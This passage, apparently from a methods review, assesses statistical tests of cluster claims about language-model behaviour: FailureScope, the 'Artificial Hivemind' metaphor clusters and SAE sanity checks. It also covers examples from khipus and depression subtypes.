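One coherent cluster contained five problems, labelled as precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory. In each, the model turned the conditions into equations, eliminated variables and solved what was left. The judges had a real chance to reject clusters like this, unlike o4-mini in Venhoff and colleagues' pipeline, so their verdicts are good evidence that the signatures carry information about how a model solves a problem.

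These comparisons are weaker evidence for the boundaries between clusters. The five solutions nearest a centre are close to one another, while the control solutions come from all over the data. Even if approaches blended smoothly into each other, neighbouring solutions would share an approach and random ones would not. A better control would use a randomly chosen solution and its four nearest neighbours, regardless of cluster boundaries. If the judges found those sets as coherent as the ones nearest a centre, the signatures would be informative but the division into clusters would add little.

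The team also clustered the same solutions by their text. In 82% of the text clusters, more than 70% of the problems came from one topic, compared with 37% of the activation clusters. For the two competition sources, only one of 86 activation clusters was that uniform, so the activation clusters clearly don't just group problems by topic. However, the text clusters also beat every random partition in all 40 pairings. Two very different partitions of the same solutions therefore pass the test, and we can't tell from passing it which one reflects how the models organise mathematics.

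In a further experiment, the team wrote several versions of 50 problems. Some versions asked for a particular approach, and others only reworded the problem. The team then ran a new clustering of the solutions for each model. Different requested approaches landed in different clusters for 60% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model. In seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of the reworded versions stayed in the original problem's cluster. For Mistral-7B, only 48% did, so it failed the team's criteria even though its requested approaches landed in different clusters most often.

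The percentage for requested approaches counts problems where any two approaches land in different clusters, while the percentage for rewordings counts individual rewordings. For Qwen2.5-14B, requesting different approaches shifted 60% of the problems, and 22 of the 100 rewordings changed cluster. With two rewordings per problem, those 22 came from between 11 and 22 of the 50 problems, so rewording alone shifted 22% to 44% of problems. On this fairer comparison, requested approaches still had the larger effect in all seven models, but the difference is smaller than it first appears.

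Asking for an approach also changes the length and layout of a solution, which may affect the signature. And a solution could change clusters by crossing a boundary within a continuous spread as easily as by crossing a gap between separate groups. The experiment still suggests that the signatures depend on what the model does as well as on the problem it receives. Goudarzi and colleagues say readers should treat the clusters as descriptions of recurring behaviour, "not as a unique taxonomy or a complete mechanistic account".

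### Shuffled data with the old labels

In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) randomised the data instead. FailureScope groups test questions by which models fail them, so that a cluster might reveal a weakness that several models share. Its main data set has results from 18 models on 1,253 questions that at least one leading model got wrong. Saban represented each question by its 18 passes and fails, plus a small contribution from its meaning. The pipeline reduced these vectors with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together in fewer dimensions. HDBSCAN then produced 25 clusters with a silhouette of 0.119.

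Saban calls that number modest and defends it with a permutation test. The test keeps the cluster labels from the original run but shuffles each model's results across the questions. This preserves each model's overall pass rate but removes any tendency for models to fail the same questions. In the run used for this test, the real data scored 0.140. The 1,000 shuffled data sets averaged −0.085, and none reached 0.140.

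After the shuffle, a question's label is almost unrelated to its new pattern of passes and fails, so the old labels amount to a nearly random partition. This makes the test much like the one Goudarzi and colleagues used. HDBSCAN's clusters were fitted to the real data, but the algorithm was not rerun on the shuffled data.

Saban states that the labels are fixed, and says that repeating the clustering 1,000 times would have used most of the experimental budget without changing the conclusion. The claim that the conclusion would not change is an assumption, since new clusters fitted to the shuffled data would score higher than the old labels do. Fewer repeats would have been enough to check it. If the real data scored higher than all 20 of 20 re-clustered shuffled data sets, the p-value would be 1/21, or just under 0.05.

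Re-clustering wouldn't fully solve the problem, because shuffling destroys every relationship between models, including those that have nothing to do with clusters. Suppose questions differ only in difficulty, and each model fails every question above a certain difficulty. The questions then form a single sequence from easy to hard, yet the models' failures are strongly related, and the shuffled data look very different from the original data. A more suitable null model would give each question a difficulty and each model an ability, simulate passes and fails from these, and cluster the results.

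Missing data had an even larger effect on the score. About 55% of the pass/fail entries were missing because 12 of the models had results on only three of the six benchmarks. Saban filled each gap with the model's average and also tried other methods.

| How the gaps were filled | Silhouette | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average | 0.119 | 25 |
| Question's average | 0.775 | 10 |
| Zero | 0.774 | 10 |
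| One half | 0.680 | 14 |
| No filling | 0.562 | 13 |

Saban did not choose the method with the best silhouette score, which counts in the paper's favour. But the same test results yield anywhere from 10 to 25 failure types, so that number depends heavily on a decision unrelated to the models' behaviour.

### A silhouette of 0.92

FailureScope's most impressive score, a silhouette of 0.92, comes from a second data set of 363 multi-turn conversations with five models. Saban recorded whether each model passed or failed and found six clusters. About 26% of the conversations did not belong to any cluster.

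Five pass/fail results allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns, so many of the 363 conversations must have identical results. If all the conversations in a cluster are identical, the average distance between them is 0 and each has a silhouette of 1. All five models failed essentially every attempt at the 162 conversations in the largest cluster, and all five passed the 42 conversations in another. Those two clusters hold 204 of the 267 clustered conversations, or 76%, so the average silhouette would be about 0.76 even if every other conversation scored 0.

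Five models that failed independently at random could produce a similar score. Their results would also fall on at most 32 distinct points, and HDBSCAN would make a cluster from any point shared by enough conversations. A high silhouette score here mostly reflects how few distinct values the data can take. The clusters may still be useful, since they show that all five models failed 162 conversations, mostly long ones, but counting the failure patterns would show this just as well.

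A third data set has only nine points, each combining one type of attack with one model. Saban reports a silhouette of 0.71 for three groups but cautions against comparing silhouettes across the three data sets, because they differ in their numbers of clusters and dimensions and in how much data is missing. Saban also treats one cluster of ten conversations, which only DeepSeek's model handled well, as a hypothesis to test on more data. In an earlier version with 15 clusters, GPT-5.4-nano rated only 55% of sampled questions as matching their cluster's name. The share was 93% for arithmetic clusters and 30% for parts of the largest, most mixed cluster.

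Saban argues for FailureScope mainly by testing whether its clusters are useful for models that played no part in forming them. For each of the 18 models in turn, Saban built the taxonomy from the other 17 and used a small sample of questions to rank the held-out model's weaknesses. With 50 questions spread over the clusters, the correlation with the true ranking (Kendall's τ) was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for random questions and 0.64 for questions spread evenly over the benchmarks. The advantage disappeared with larger samples. At 500 questions, a method that favours questions with uncertain outcomes reached 1.00, compared with 0.82 for the taxonomy.

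This is proper held-out evidence, but the test's design partly favours the taxonomy. Each method must recover a ranking of clusters, and only the taxonomy-based method guarantees at least three questions from each cluster. Spreading questions across the groups in any partition, even an arbitrary one, would help to estimate those groups' failure rates. Saban could check how much of the gain comes from these particular clusters by repeating the test with random groups of the same sizes.

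Saban also predicted which clusters a held-out model would mostly fail. Copying the results of the most similar model gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for averaging over five similar models and 0.74 for a majority vote of all models. Models that resemble each other on some questions evidently fail similar kinds of questions elsewhere, which is useful to know whether or not there are gaps between those kinds of questions.

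### Clustering the surrogate data too

A fair baseline has to give data without clusters the same opportunities as the real data. The procedure is simple:

1. Run the whole pipeline on the real data, including the choice of k, and record the final score.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance of the data before any processing. The covariance describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.
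3. Draw the same number of points from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
4. Run the whole pipeline on these surrogate data, again including the choice of k, and record the final score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. If r of the B surrogate data sets score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is (r + 1)/(B + 1).

The choice of k should be repeated on each surrogate data set, because the best of several scores is higher than a typical one. Goudarzi and colleagues picked the best silhouette from eight values of k, so the best of eight should be used for each surrogate too. Steps such as UMAP should also be repeated, because they can create clumps that were not in the original data.

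This null model is strict because real clusters that lie far apart along some direction increase the variance in that direction, which stretches the surrogate cloud in the same way. Clear clusters should still separate better than the surrogate data. The best split of the six points 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 into two groups leaves 4% of their variance within the groups, while the best split of a normal distribution with the same variance leaves 36%.

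Published tests of this kind on language-model activations seem to be rare. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) comes closest. For each token in a text collection, Abrahao averaged the activations from which a model had to predict that token, then used k-means to sort these averages into categories. By a standard measure of spread, the categories were 20 to 31 times tighter than shuffled ones for about 500 common tokens, and 703 to 865 times tighter for a vocabulary of about 25,000.

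Numbers like these are weak evidence of learned structure, because surrogates with no linguistic content also produce large ones. Clusters in normally distributed point clouds with the same covariance as the real activations were 12 to 25 times tighter than shuffled categories for the small vocabulary and 458 to 769 times tighter for the large one. The ratios for real activations were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as high as those for the surrogates. Abrahao concludes that "the ratio chiefly measures what k-means does to any anisotropic point cloud", meaning one stretched more in some directions than others.

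Abrahao notes that the remaining factor is a lower bound because the null model is strict, but the factor isn't evidence of separated clusters. Abrahao also set the number of categories in advance, usually to 10, so the comparison doesn't cover the choice of k. This matters little for the shares of variance that the paper mainly reports, because those results hold for 10, 20 and 50 categories and for ordinary parts of speech.

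### Choosing what the surrogates keep

*Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (Contreras, 2026) shows how much can depend on the null model. Khipus are knotted cords that the Inka used to keep records. Contreras described 619 of them by 27 features, such as the number of cords and the direction of their twist, and found three clusters with UMAP and HDBSCAN. Contreras then ran the same steps on 1,000 surrogate data sets drawn from a normal distribution and on 1,000 in which each feature was shuffled separately.

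| Where Contreras calculated the silhouette | Real data | p, normal surrogates | p, shuffled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two UMAP dimensions | 0.817 | 0.001 or less | 0.159 |
| Original 27 features | 0.062 | 0.036 | 0.949 |

The silhouette score in the UMAP dimensions would count as strong structure, but the score in the original features shows almost none. The real data also appeared more clustered than the normal surrogates, but not more than the shuffled data. Normal surrogates keep the relationships between features but not each feature's distribution, and many khipu features are zero for a large share of the khipus. Shuffling does the reverse. Contreras therefore attributes the difference from the normal surrogates to the features' distributions. Drawing normal surrogates and then replacing each value with the feature's real value of the same rank would keep both the relationships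 and the distributions, at least approximately.

The clusters reflected differences in how the khipus had been recorded. In one cluster, no cord's twist was recorded as either of the two usual directions. In another, most entries were unspecified, and in the third, nearly all the recorded twists were in the same direction. A simple rule based only on missing information predicted a khipu's cluster correctly 91% of the time, compared with 72% for always guessing the largest cluster. So even a significant result would not have shown that the Inka made three kinds of khipu.

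Massive activations are also a problem for normal surrogates. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used random directions with the same covariance as real activations to test whether two directions in a model were unusually similar. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions pointed along it. The 95th percentile of their similarity was 0.995 out of 1, so no real pair could stand out. In OLMo-3, where the largest coordinate accounted for only 1.4% of the variance, the same percentile was 0.26.

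Reblitz-Richardson solved this by rescaling every coordinate to equal variance, leaving out start tokens and similar positions when measuring each coordinate's spread. This raised the effective number of dimensions in Qwen from 1.0 to 39. Reblitz-Richardson was comparing directions, not clusters, but a dominant coordinate should distort a clustering test too. K-means would mostly divide both the real and the surrogate data along that coordinate, so the test could miss genuine clusters in other directions.

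Start tokens could also produce a false positive. If they form a distant clump in the real data, surrogates drawn from a normal distribution with the same variance would contain only a stretched cloud. The test would correctly detect a difference, but a researcher might mistake it for evidence of distinct kinds of behaviour. Researchers need to check for such tokens before generating the surrogates.

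### Four established tests

Statisticians have several tests that can return a single cluster. They differ mainly in what they assume a single cluster looks like.

The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced in 2001, compares inertia with the inertia of points spread evenly through a box around the data:

Gap(k) = average of log(inertia of the even data) − log(inertia of the real data)

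The usual rule selects the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus a standard error. When the data come from one normal distribution on a line, going from one centre to two divides the inertia by 2.75, compared with 4 for the evenly spread points of the baseline. The gap therefore shrinks, and the rule correctly stops at k = 1. If the real data are also evenly spread, their inertia and the baseline's fall together, and chance affects which k is selected. This may be why Schubert got unstable results on evenly spread data.

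The method fails when the box describes unclustered data poorly, as it does for a stretched cloud that lies diagonally across it. Aligning the box with the data's longest axes fixes this for the stretched cloud, but not for curved data. Points spread evenly around a ring form no separate clusters, yet their inertia eventually falls as 1/k², while that of a filled square falls as 1/k. The gap therefore keeps growing with k, and the rule can cut the ring into many pieces. *Semiparametric Elliptical Mixture Clustering for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) reports that taking the largest gap can also choose too many clusters in high dimensions, because the gap may keep rising as an algorithm adds small artificial clusters. Its method uses the standard-error rule instead.

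SigClust assumes that a single cluster is a normal cloud, which may be stretched. It splits the data in two, measures the share of variance left within the halves, and compares it with the share left after splitting simulated normal clouds that have the same variances along their axes. Huang and colleagues developed their formula for a version of this test. SigClust allows for correlated coordinates, so it suits activations better than a comparison with an evenly filled box. But it counts any departure from normality that makes a cut more effective as evidence of clusters. An evenly filled line keeps 25% of its variance after the cut, compared with 36% for a normal distribution, so with enough points SigClust would find clusters in it. Heavy tails have the opposite effect. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, keeps about 50%, so SigClust could miss real groups with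 tails like that. It also tests only one cluster against two, so researchers who want a larger k have to apply it again to each half.

The parametric bootstrap can compare a model with k groups to one with k + 1, for any k. Researchers fit a model with k groups, usually a mixture of normal distributions, and measure how much an extra group improves the fit. They then simulate data from the k-group model, fit both models to each simulated data set, and count how often the improvement is at least as large as in the real data. Starting at k = 1, they add groups until improvements that large are common in the simulated data.

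The bootstrap works well if the groups are normally distributed. If they are not, the model may fit several normal distributions to one skewed or curved group. Even a correct number of groups may not mean that the clusters are separated. Two normal groups of equal size and width combine into a single peak when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart, so the bootstrap can find two groups where there is no gap. For activations of 1,536 numbers, a full covariance matrix has about 1.2 million entries to estimate for each group, so researchers have to simplify the model or reduce the data's dimensions first.

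The dip test is the most direct check for a gap. It measures how far the distribution of values along one dimension is from the closest distribution with a single peak. Unlike the other three tests, it should classify an evenly filled line, a normal distribution and a skewed group with one peak all as single groups.

The dip test's main limitation is that it handles only one dimension. Researchers can project activations onto the line between two cluster centres, but k-means chose those centres to divide the data well, so the ordinary p-value is too small. With fewer points than dimensions, some projection will separate any two groups perfectly. Repeating the clustering and projection on surrogate data would correct for this. The test also misses small groups, so a rare behaviour could go undetected even if it were completely separate. This is because the dip can't exceed half the smaller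 group's share of the points. If the 88 start tokens in the Pythia-160M data form a distant clump among 65,705 activations, the dip is at most 0.0007, while a significant result would need roughly 0.002.

A reasonable way to test a behaviour taxonomy would be to run the whole pipeline on covariance-matched surrogates to see whether the taxonomy's score is unusual. Dip tests between each pair of neighbouring clusters would then show which boundaries lie in a gap.

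### Untrained networks

Randomising the network tests whether the categories come from training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before any training, and models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

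A language model wrote a description of each SAE unit from examples that activated it, then used the description to predict which marked words in new texts had activated the unit. The scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the gap was wider in the small models. As a control, the team replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the score dropped to near chance.

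A network with random parameters still maps the same word to similar activations, so an SAE can find units for particular words, and a language model can describe them accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each unit. In trained networks, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features, while in randomised networks they still mostly responded to one token or a few. So the trained networks had learned something that the description score did not detect.

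This is a serious problem for taxonomies that rely on names, because even accurate names can describe patterns in the text that an untrained network preserves. However, a random network is not a null model for clusters, because it may preserve distinct groups that already exist in the text. Those groups would be real, even though the model did not learn them. Goudarzi and colleagues could use this baseline by running the trained models' solutions through randomised copies of the models, clustering the resulting signatures and giving the clusters to the same judges. If the judges found similar coherence, the approaches would be visible in the solutions themselves and would provide little evidence about the trained model's computation.

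Other measures do separate trained from untrained networks. Abrahao found that categories accounted for 0.2% of the variance in OLMo-2 before training and 10.8% at the end of its main training. The categories came from running k-means on the final model, which gives that model an advantage much like that of the fixed labels in FailureScope. But the variance explained by categories based on parts of speech changed similarly during training, so the difference can't come only from the clustering.

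### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. They first tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, giving each SAE a dictionary of the same size. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A correct dictionary size therefore does not guarantee correct categories.

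The team then trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One baseline fixed each unit's output direction at a random starting value. Another fixed the weights that determine when a unit activates. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let the output directions move but kept their cosine similarity to the random start at 0.8 or higher.

The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched the fully trained ones. They scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, on an interpretability test similar to the one Heap and colleagues used, and they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. The team also used two scores from the *SAEBench* benchmark (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). The soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.69 against 0.72 on the first, which measures how well a single unit detects a known concept, such as sentiment. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on the second, which measures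 how cleanly someone can edit one fact by changing the units, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still associates the city with French.

Soft-frozen directions are far from random, though. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction orthogonal to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline therefore allows substantial learning, and its success mainly shows that small adjustments to random directions are enough for high scores.

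The fully frozen versions did worse on some measures, explaining only 58% to 60% of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.63 on editing facts. However, SAEs with random output directions could match the trained ones at detecting concepts, with both scoring 0.70 in one setting. The team suggests that a dictionary with tens of thousands of units will contain some that match a given concept by chance. This makes concept detection a poor test of whether an SAE has found a model's own categories, though reconstruction and editing do distinguish trained SAEs from fully random ones.

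Venhoff and colleagues used dictionaries of 5 to 50 units, where a lucky match is much less likely, so these results may not carry over to their taxonomy. They could run the same check with little effort by freezing 15 random directions, training the rest of the SAE, naming the resulting categories with o4-mini and grading them as before. If the random categories received similar grades, high grades would not be evidence that the original 15 were reasoning mechanisms in the model.

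## The disputed claim that model answers form two clusters

Researchers can also arrive at a number of clusters by looking at a plot. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the 1,250 answers formed two clusters. Answers in the larger cluster described time as a river, and those in the smaller one described it as a weaver. They used the example to illustrate their broader argument that different models answer open-ended questions so similarly that relying on them could narrow human thought.

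The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The technology news site The Decoder repeated the claim of "only two dominant clusters". The University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2026), opened its award announcement with the time metaphor.

### Two regions on a plot

Jiang and colleagues turned each answer into a sentence embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the embeddings spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. Plotting the embeddings along these two directions shows as much of their spread as a flat projection can.

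The caption describes the answers as "clustered by applying PCA", but PCA doesn't assign points to clusters or choose the number of clusters, k. The paper gives no clustering algorithm, score or range of k for this figure, so the number two seems to come from looking at the plot.

A PCA plot is a projection, so groups with a clear gap between them on the plot must also be apart in the full data. A visible gap is therefore fair evidence of at least two groups. It can't show that there are only two, because groups that overlap on the plot may separate along the axes that PCA dropped.

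Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested the claim on new answers and on some of the original team's. For the new answers, they fixed twelve topics, including time, love, silence, the Internet and food, before collecting any data. They asked each of 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a metaphor about each topic 50 times, which gave 9,000 answers. They used the original team's embedding model and a second one from Google.

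The original team also shared 2,150 time metaphors from 43 open-weight models. The plot with two clusters used a different set of answers, which included closed models such as GPT-4o, so the re-analysis never tests the plot's exact 1,250 points.

The first two axes accounted for 25% to 41% of the variance in the new answers, depending on the topic and the embedding model. They accounted for only 18% to 19% in the original team's answers, so the plot leaves out most of the variation. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that two tight clusters would have put most of the variance on the first few axes.

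That rules out tight clusters, but two loose clusters could still be well separated. Suppose two equally large round clouds in 100 dimensions each have a variance of 1 along every axis, and their centres are 10 apart. Almost no points would lie midway between them. The separation adds 25 to the variance along one axis, so the total variance is 125, and the first two axes account for 27 of it, or about 22%. A low share means the plot is a poor summary of the data, but it doesn't determine how many clusters there are.

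Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted their own answers and saw about six groups for time. Counting by eye is no more reliable on the new plot than on the old one, but the different result shows how easily the count can change.

### Three ways to count the same answers

The team then counted clusters with three methods that don't require a fixed k. The main text describes the embeddings as full-dimensional, but according to the appendix these counts come from shortened versions, mostly with 128 dimensions.

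One method was a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of K groups, each with its own centre, width and share of the points. The team rescaled every embedding to length 1, so the points lie on the surface of a sphere. They therefore used the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is the equivalent of a round normal cloud on a sphere. They tried values of K from 1 to 750 and kept the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

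BIC = p × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here n is the number of answers, p is the number of fitted values, and L is the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits. In 128 dimensions, each cluster adds about 129 values: 127 for the direction of its centre, one for its width and one for its share of the answers. With 750 answers, an extra cluster must raise ln L by about 427, or 0.57 per answer, to improve BIC. BIC selected between 22 and 41 clusters per topic.

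Because the fitted groups are round, BIC can divide one long or curved cloud of answers into several groups. Extra groups also pass the BIC test more easily as the sample grows. With 2,150 answers, an extra group has to raise ln L by only 0.23 per answer, so BIC can favour finer divisions.

HDBSCAN looks for dense regions instead. In effect, it links every pair of answers within a certain distance of each other, then gradually reduces that distance. A connected group breaks up as its longer links disappear. A piece that breaks off counts as a new cluster if it has at least a minimum number of members, and as noise if it is smaller. The algorithm keeps the clusters that persist best as the distance shrinks, and k is the number it keeps.

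With a minimum cluster size of 15 answers, HDBSCAN found between 6 and 17 clusters per topic, with a median of 11.5 over the twelve topics. The median rose to 32.5 when the minimum was 5 and fell to 4 when it was 50.

The spectral eigengap method estimates the number of clusters, k, from a network that links each answer to its 20 nearest neighbours. In the simplest version, we calculate the eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian matrix, which reflect how easily the network can be divided into separate pieces. Each completely separate piece adds an eigenvalue of 0, and pieces with only a few links between them add values close to 0. We sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and find the biggest jump from one to the next. The number of eigenvalues before that jump is k.

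For example, linking each of the points 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 to its two nearest neighbours forms two separate triangles. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The biggest jump comes after the second value, so the rule picks k = 2. But six evenly spaced points, linked the same way, give 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The biggest jump again comes after the second value, so the rule finds two clusters where there is no gap. Almost any list of numbers has a biggest jump, just as it has an elbow. For the twelve topics, the eigengap rule gave estimates of between 4 and 23 clusters.

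| Answers | Mixture with BIC | HDBSCAN | Eigengap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve topics, 750 new answers each | 22–41 | 6–17 | 4–23 |
| Time only, 750 new answers | 31 | 11 | 14 |
| Time, original team's 2,150 answers | 42 | 5 | 4 |
| Time, samples of 750 from those | 16–18 | 2–3 | 1–3 |

BIC never selected a number of clusters close to two. Results from the other methods count less clearly against the original claim, especially in the samples of 750, where HDBSCAN found two or three clusters and the eigengap method found one to three. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the coarser geometry of the original team's answers, which leads these methods to merge neighbouring clusters. That may be right, but a density method such as HDBSCAN should merge clusters that have no clear gap between them.

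Three settings gave exactly two clusters on the original team's full set. Schaeffer and colleagues describe all three as deliberately coarse, but that is true only of HDBSCAN with a minimum size of 50 and the eigengap with 50 neighbours. The third, HDBSCAN with a minimum size of 10, is finer than the 15 they used for their main results, and it gave two clusters on embeddings from the model that the original team had used. Two is therefore a possible answer for those data, although most settings give more.

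The methods also disagree too much to establish another number in place of two. On the original team's answers, the highest count is ten times the lowest, partly because each method counts something different: round pieces that describe the data efficiently, dense regions above a minimum size, or weakly linked parts of a network. Even a single method can support several counts almost equally well, as BIC did with 32, 66 and 67 groups for one subset of the time metaphors.

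The number of clusters BIC selected also fell from 42 to between 16 and 18 in smaller samples. Those samples covered 15 models instead of 43, which might explain some of the drop, but a count that depends this much on how many answers are collected is hard to interpret as the number of ideas in them.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't report running the three methods on surrogate data. If BIC selected 30 groups for a smooth cloud with the same covariance as the real embeddings, the 31 groups it selected for the time metaphors would not be evidence against two clusters, or against one.

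### One river and a long tail

The best evidence in the re-analysis comes from sorting the metaphors by what they compare time to, without using embeddings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 recorded the comparison in each answer and could add a new category when an answer needed one, so nobody had to set the number of categories in advance. The team labelled 15 answers by hand as examples.

As a check, another instance of Claude labelled 100 answers from each set without seeing the categories. Its main label matched one of the recorded labels for all 100 of the new answers and for 96 of the original team's. Two instances of one model could make the same mistakes, but it is usually easy to see whether an answer compares time to a river.

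| Answers | River | Next most common | Weaving | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, all 750 | 80.5% | Sculptor, 18.4% | 13.6% | 6.23 |
| New models, 617 with a single metaphor | 85.1% | Pickpocket, 5.2% | 3.9% | 1.86 |
| Original team's models, all 2,150 | 90.2% | Thief, 4.5% | 3.3% | 7.11 |

The percentages can add up to more than 100 because some answers contain several metaphors. The effective number of categories is

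exp(−Σ p × ln p)

where p is each category's share of all the comparisons. Two equally common metaphors have an effective number of 2, and three equally common ones have 3. Rare categories add little. If one metaphor has a share of 88% and twelve others have 1% each, the effective number is only 1.94, although there are thirteen metaphors.

That is nearly the same effective number as for two equal groups, so 1.86 for the single-metaphor answers could easily be mistaken for support for the original claim. In these answers, one metaphor is very common and no other comes close. Weaving is only third, behind the pickpocket. Someone who read that the answers form two clusters would probably imagine a second group much larger than 3.9%.

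Weaving may have been more common in the 1,250 plotted answers, since the original team's 43 models don't include the closed ones. Labelling those answers would show whether it was.

The gap between 6.23 and 1.86 comes from answers that offer a list of metaphors. These lists made up 132 of the 750 answers (18%) but contributed half of all the comparisons. Three of Google's Gemini models gave lists in more than 80% of their answers, while OpenAI's models never did. Of the 37 things that models compared time to, 26 appeared only in lists.

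Schaeffer and colleagues describe the overall shape as one dominant metaphor with a heavy tail of rarer ones. The dominant metaphor appears however they count, but most of the tail depends on the lists. The original team's set has a similar problem, because one model that answers with brainstorming lists supplied 37% of the comparisons. Leaving that model out lowers the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

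The labels also depend on the level of detail chosen. A coarser labelling might merge "ocean" and "tide" into "river". A finer one could split the river metaphors by the point they make. Claude recorded 49 different points about time under "river" in the new answers, with an effective number of about 15. Someone worried about repeated imagery would group the river metaphors together, while someone interested in what models say about time might count the points separately.

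Schaeffer and colleagues think that the right way to make answers more varied depends on whether the pool of answers has a tail. Jiang and colleagues had tried a sampling method to increase variety, found that the answers stayed similar, and called for changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that a pool with two clusters and no tail would need such changes, but argue that a tail means other metaphors are already available and a better prompt can bring them out. But answers to one prompt can't show what a model would write in response to another, so prompting might have worked even without a tail.

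The team's direct test of prompting is more useful. They tried five rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective ones, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that Claude could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

### Similarity without a count

The re-analysis agrees with the original paper that the answers are concentrated, and it reproduces one of that paper's main measurements. Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt usually exceeds 0.8, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. In the new answers, the average was 0.805. Time was a favourable example, though, because of the twelve topics, it had the most similar answers within each model and the third most similar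 across all the models.

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how surprising a similarity of 0.8 is. The original paper compared it only with the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, which is 0.1 to 0.2. Like a random partition, this baseline is easy to beat, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and often a style.

They therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when Claude decided which ideas were different and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of the same-prompt pairs in the original paper. So the models repeat ideas more than this baseline would suggest, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts implies.

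The clustering version of this baseline used a fixed k for 34 of the 50 prompts, because HDBSCAN gave unusable results for them. The team split the answers to those prompts into five clusters, then repeated the analysis with three and with eight. The median only moved between 0.715 and 0.728. The result doesn't need the right k, because it only requires pairs of answers from different parts of the data.

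Neither paper compares the models' answers with people's. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and people might choose it just as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use the results.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Hatzel, 2026) compares models with people on a different task, story writing. The study used human-written stories and prompts from an online writing forum, and collected similarity judgements from people and automatic methods on stories by ten models. The models' stories were consistently more similar to each other than the human-written ones were. This supports the general worry about sameness without counting clusters. Sameness in this sense depends on how widely the answers spread, so models could repeat themselves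 more than people do whether their answers form two groups, forty or none.

Jiang and colleagues don't seem to have published a separate reply, but they have changed the wording of their paper. The original caption, as quoted in the re-analysis, said that the answers "form just two primary clusters". It now refers to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", which the plot can support. They also now say that the similarity of unrelated answers is not a matched baseline, and they present training as one part of a broader solution. These changes correspond closely to the three main criticisms, although the revised paper doesn't cite the re-analysis. In the limitations section, they still call the river and the weaver a clear pattern, but accept that this division may oversimplify creative expression.

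## Cluster claims retested in psychiatry, microbiology and genomics

Psychiatrists and biologists argued about cluster counts before anyone clustered a language model's answers, and other teams have since retested some of their best-known claims.

### Four kinds of depression

People with depression can have quite different symptoms and respond to different treatments. In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016) looked for subtypes in brain scans. They scanned patients at rest and measured how closely activity in each pair of 258 brain regions rose and fell together, which gave about 33,000 numbers per patient. They kept the numbers that correlated with at least one of 17 symptoms, then used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to find weighted mixes of these numbers that best tracked weighted mixes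 of symptoms. One mix of brain measurements tracked loss of pleasure and another tracked anxiety.

The team represented each of 220 patients as a point in two dimensions, then applied hierarchical clustering to the points. They settled on four "biotypes", partly because four clusters gave the highest variance ratio and partly because each group was large enough for further comparisons. In Schubert's simulations, the variance ratio was also highest at four clusters for data drawn from a single normal distribution.

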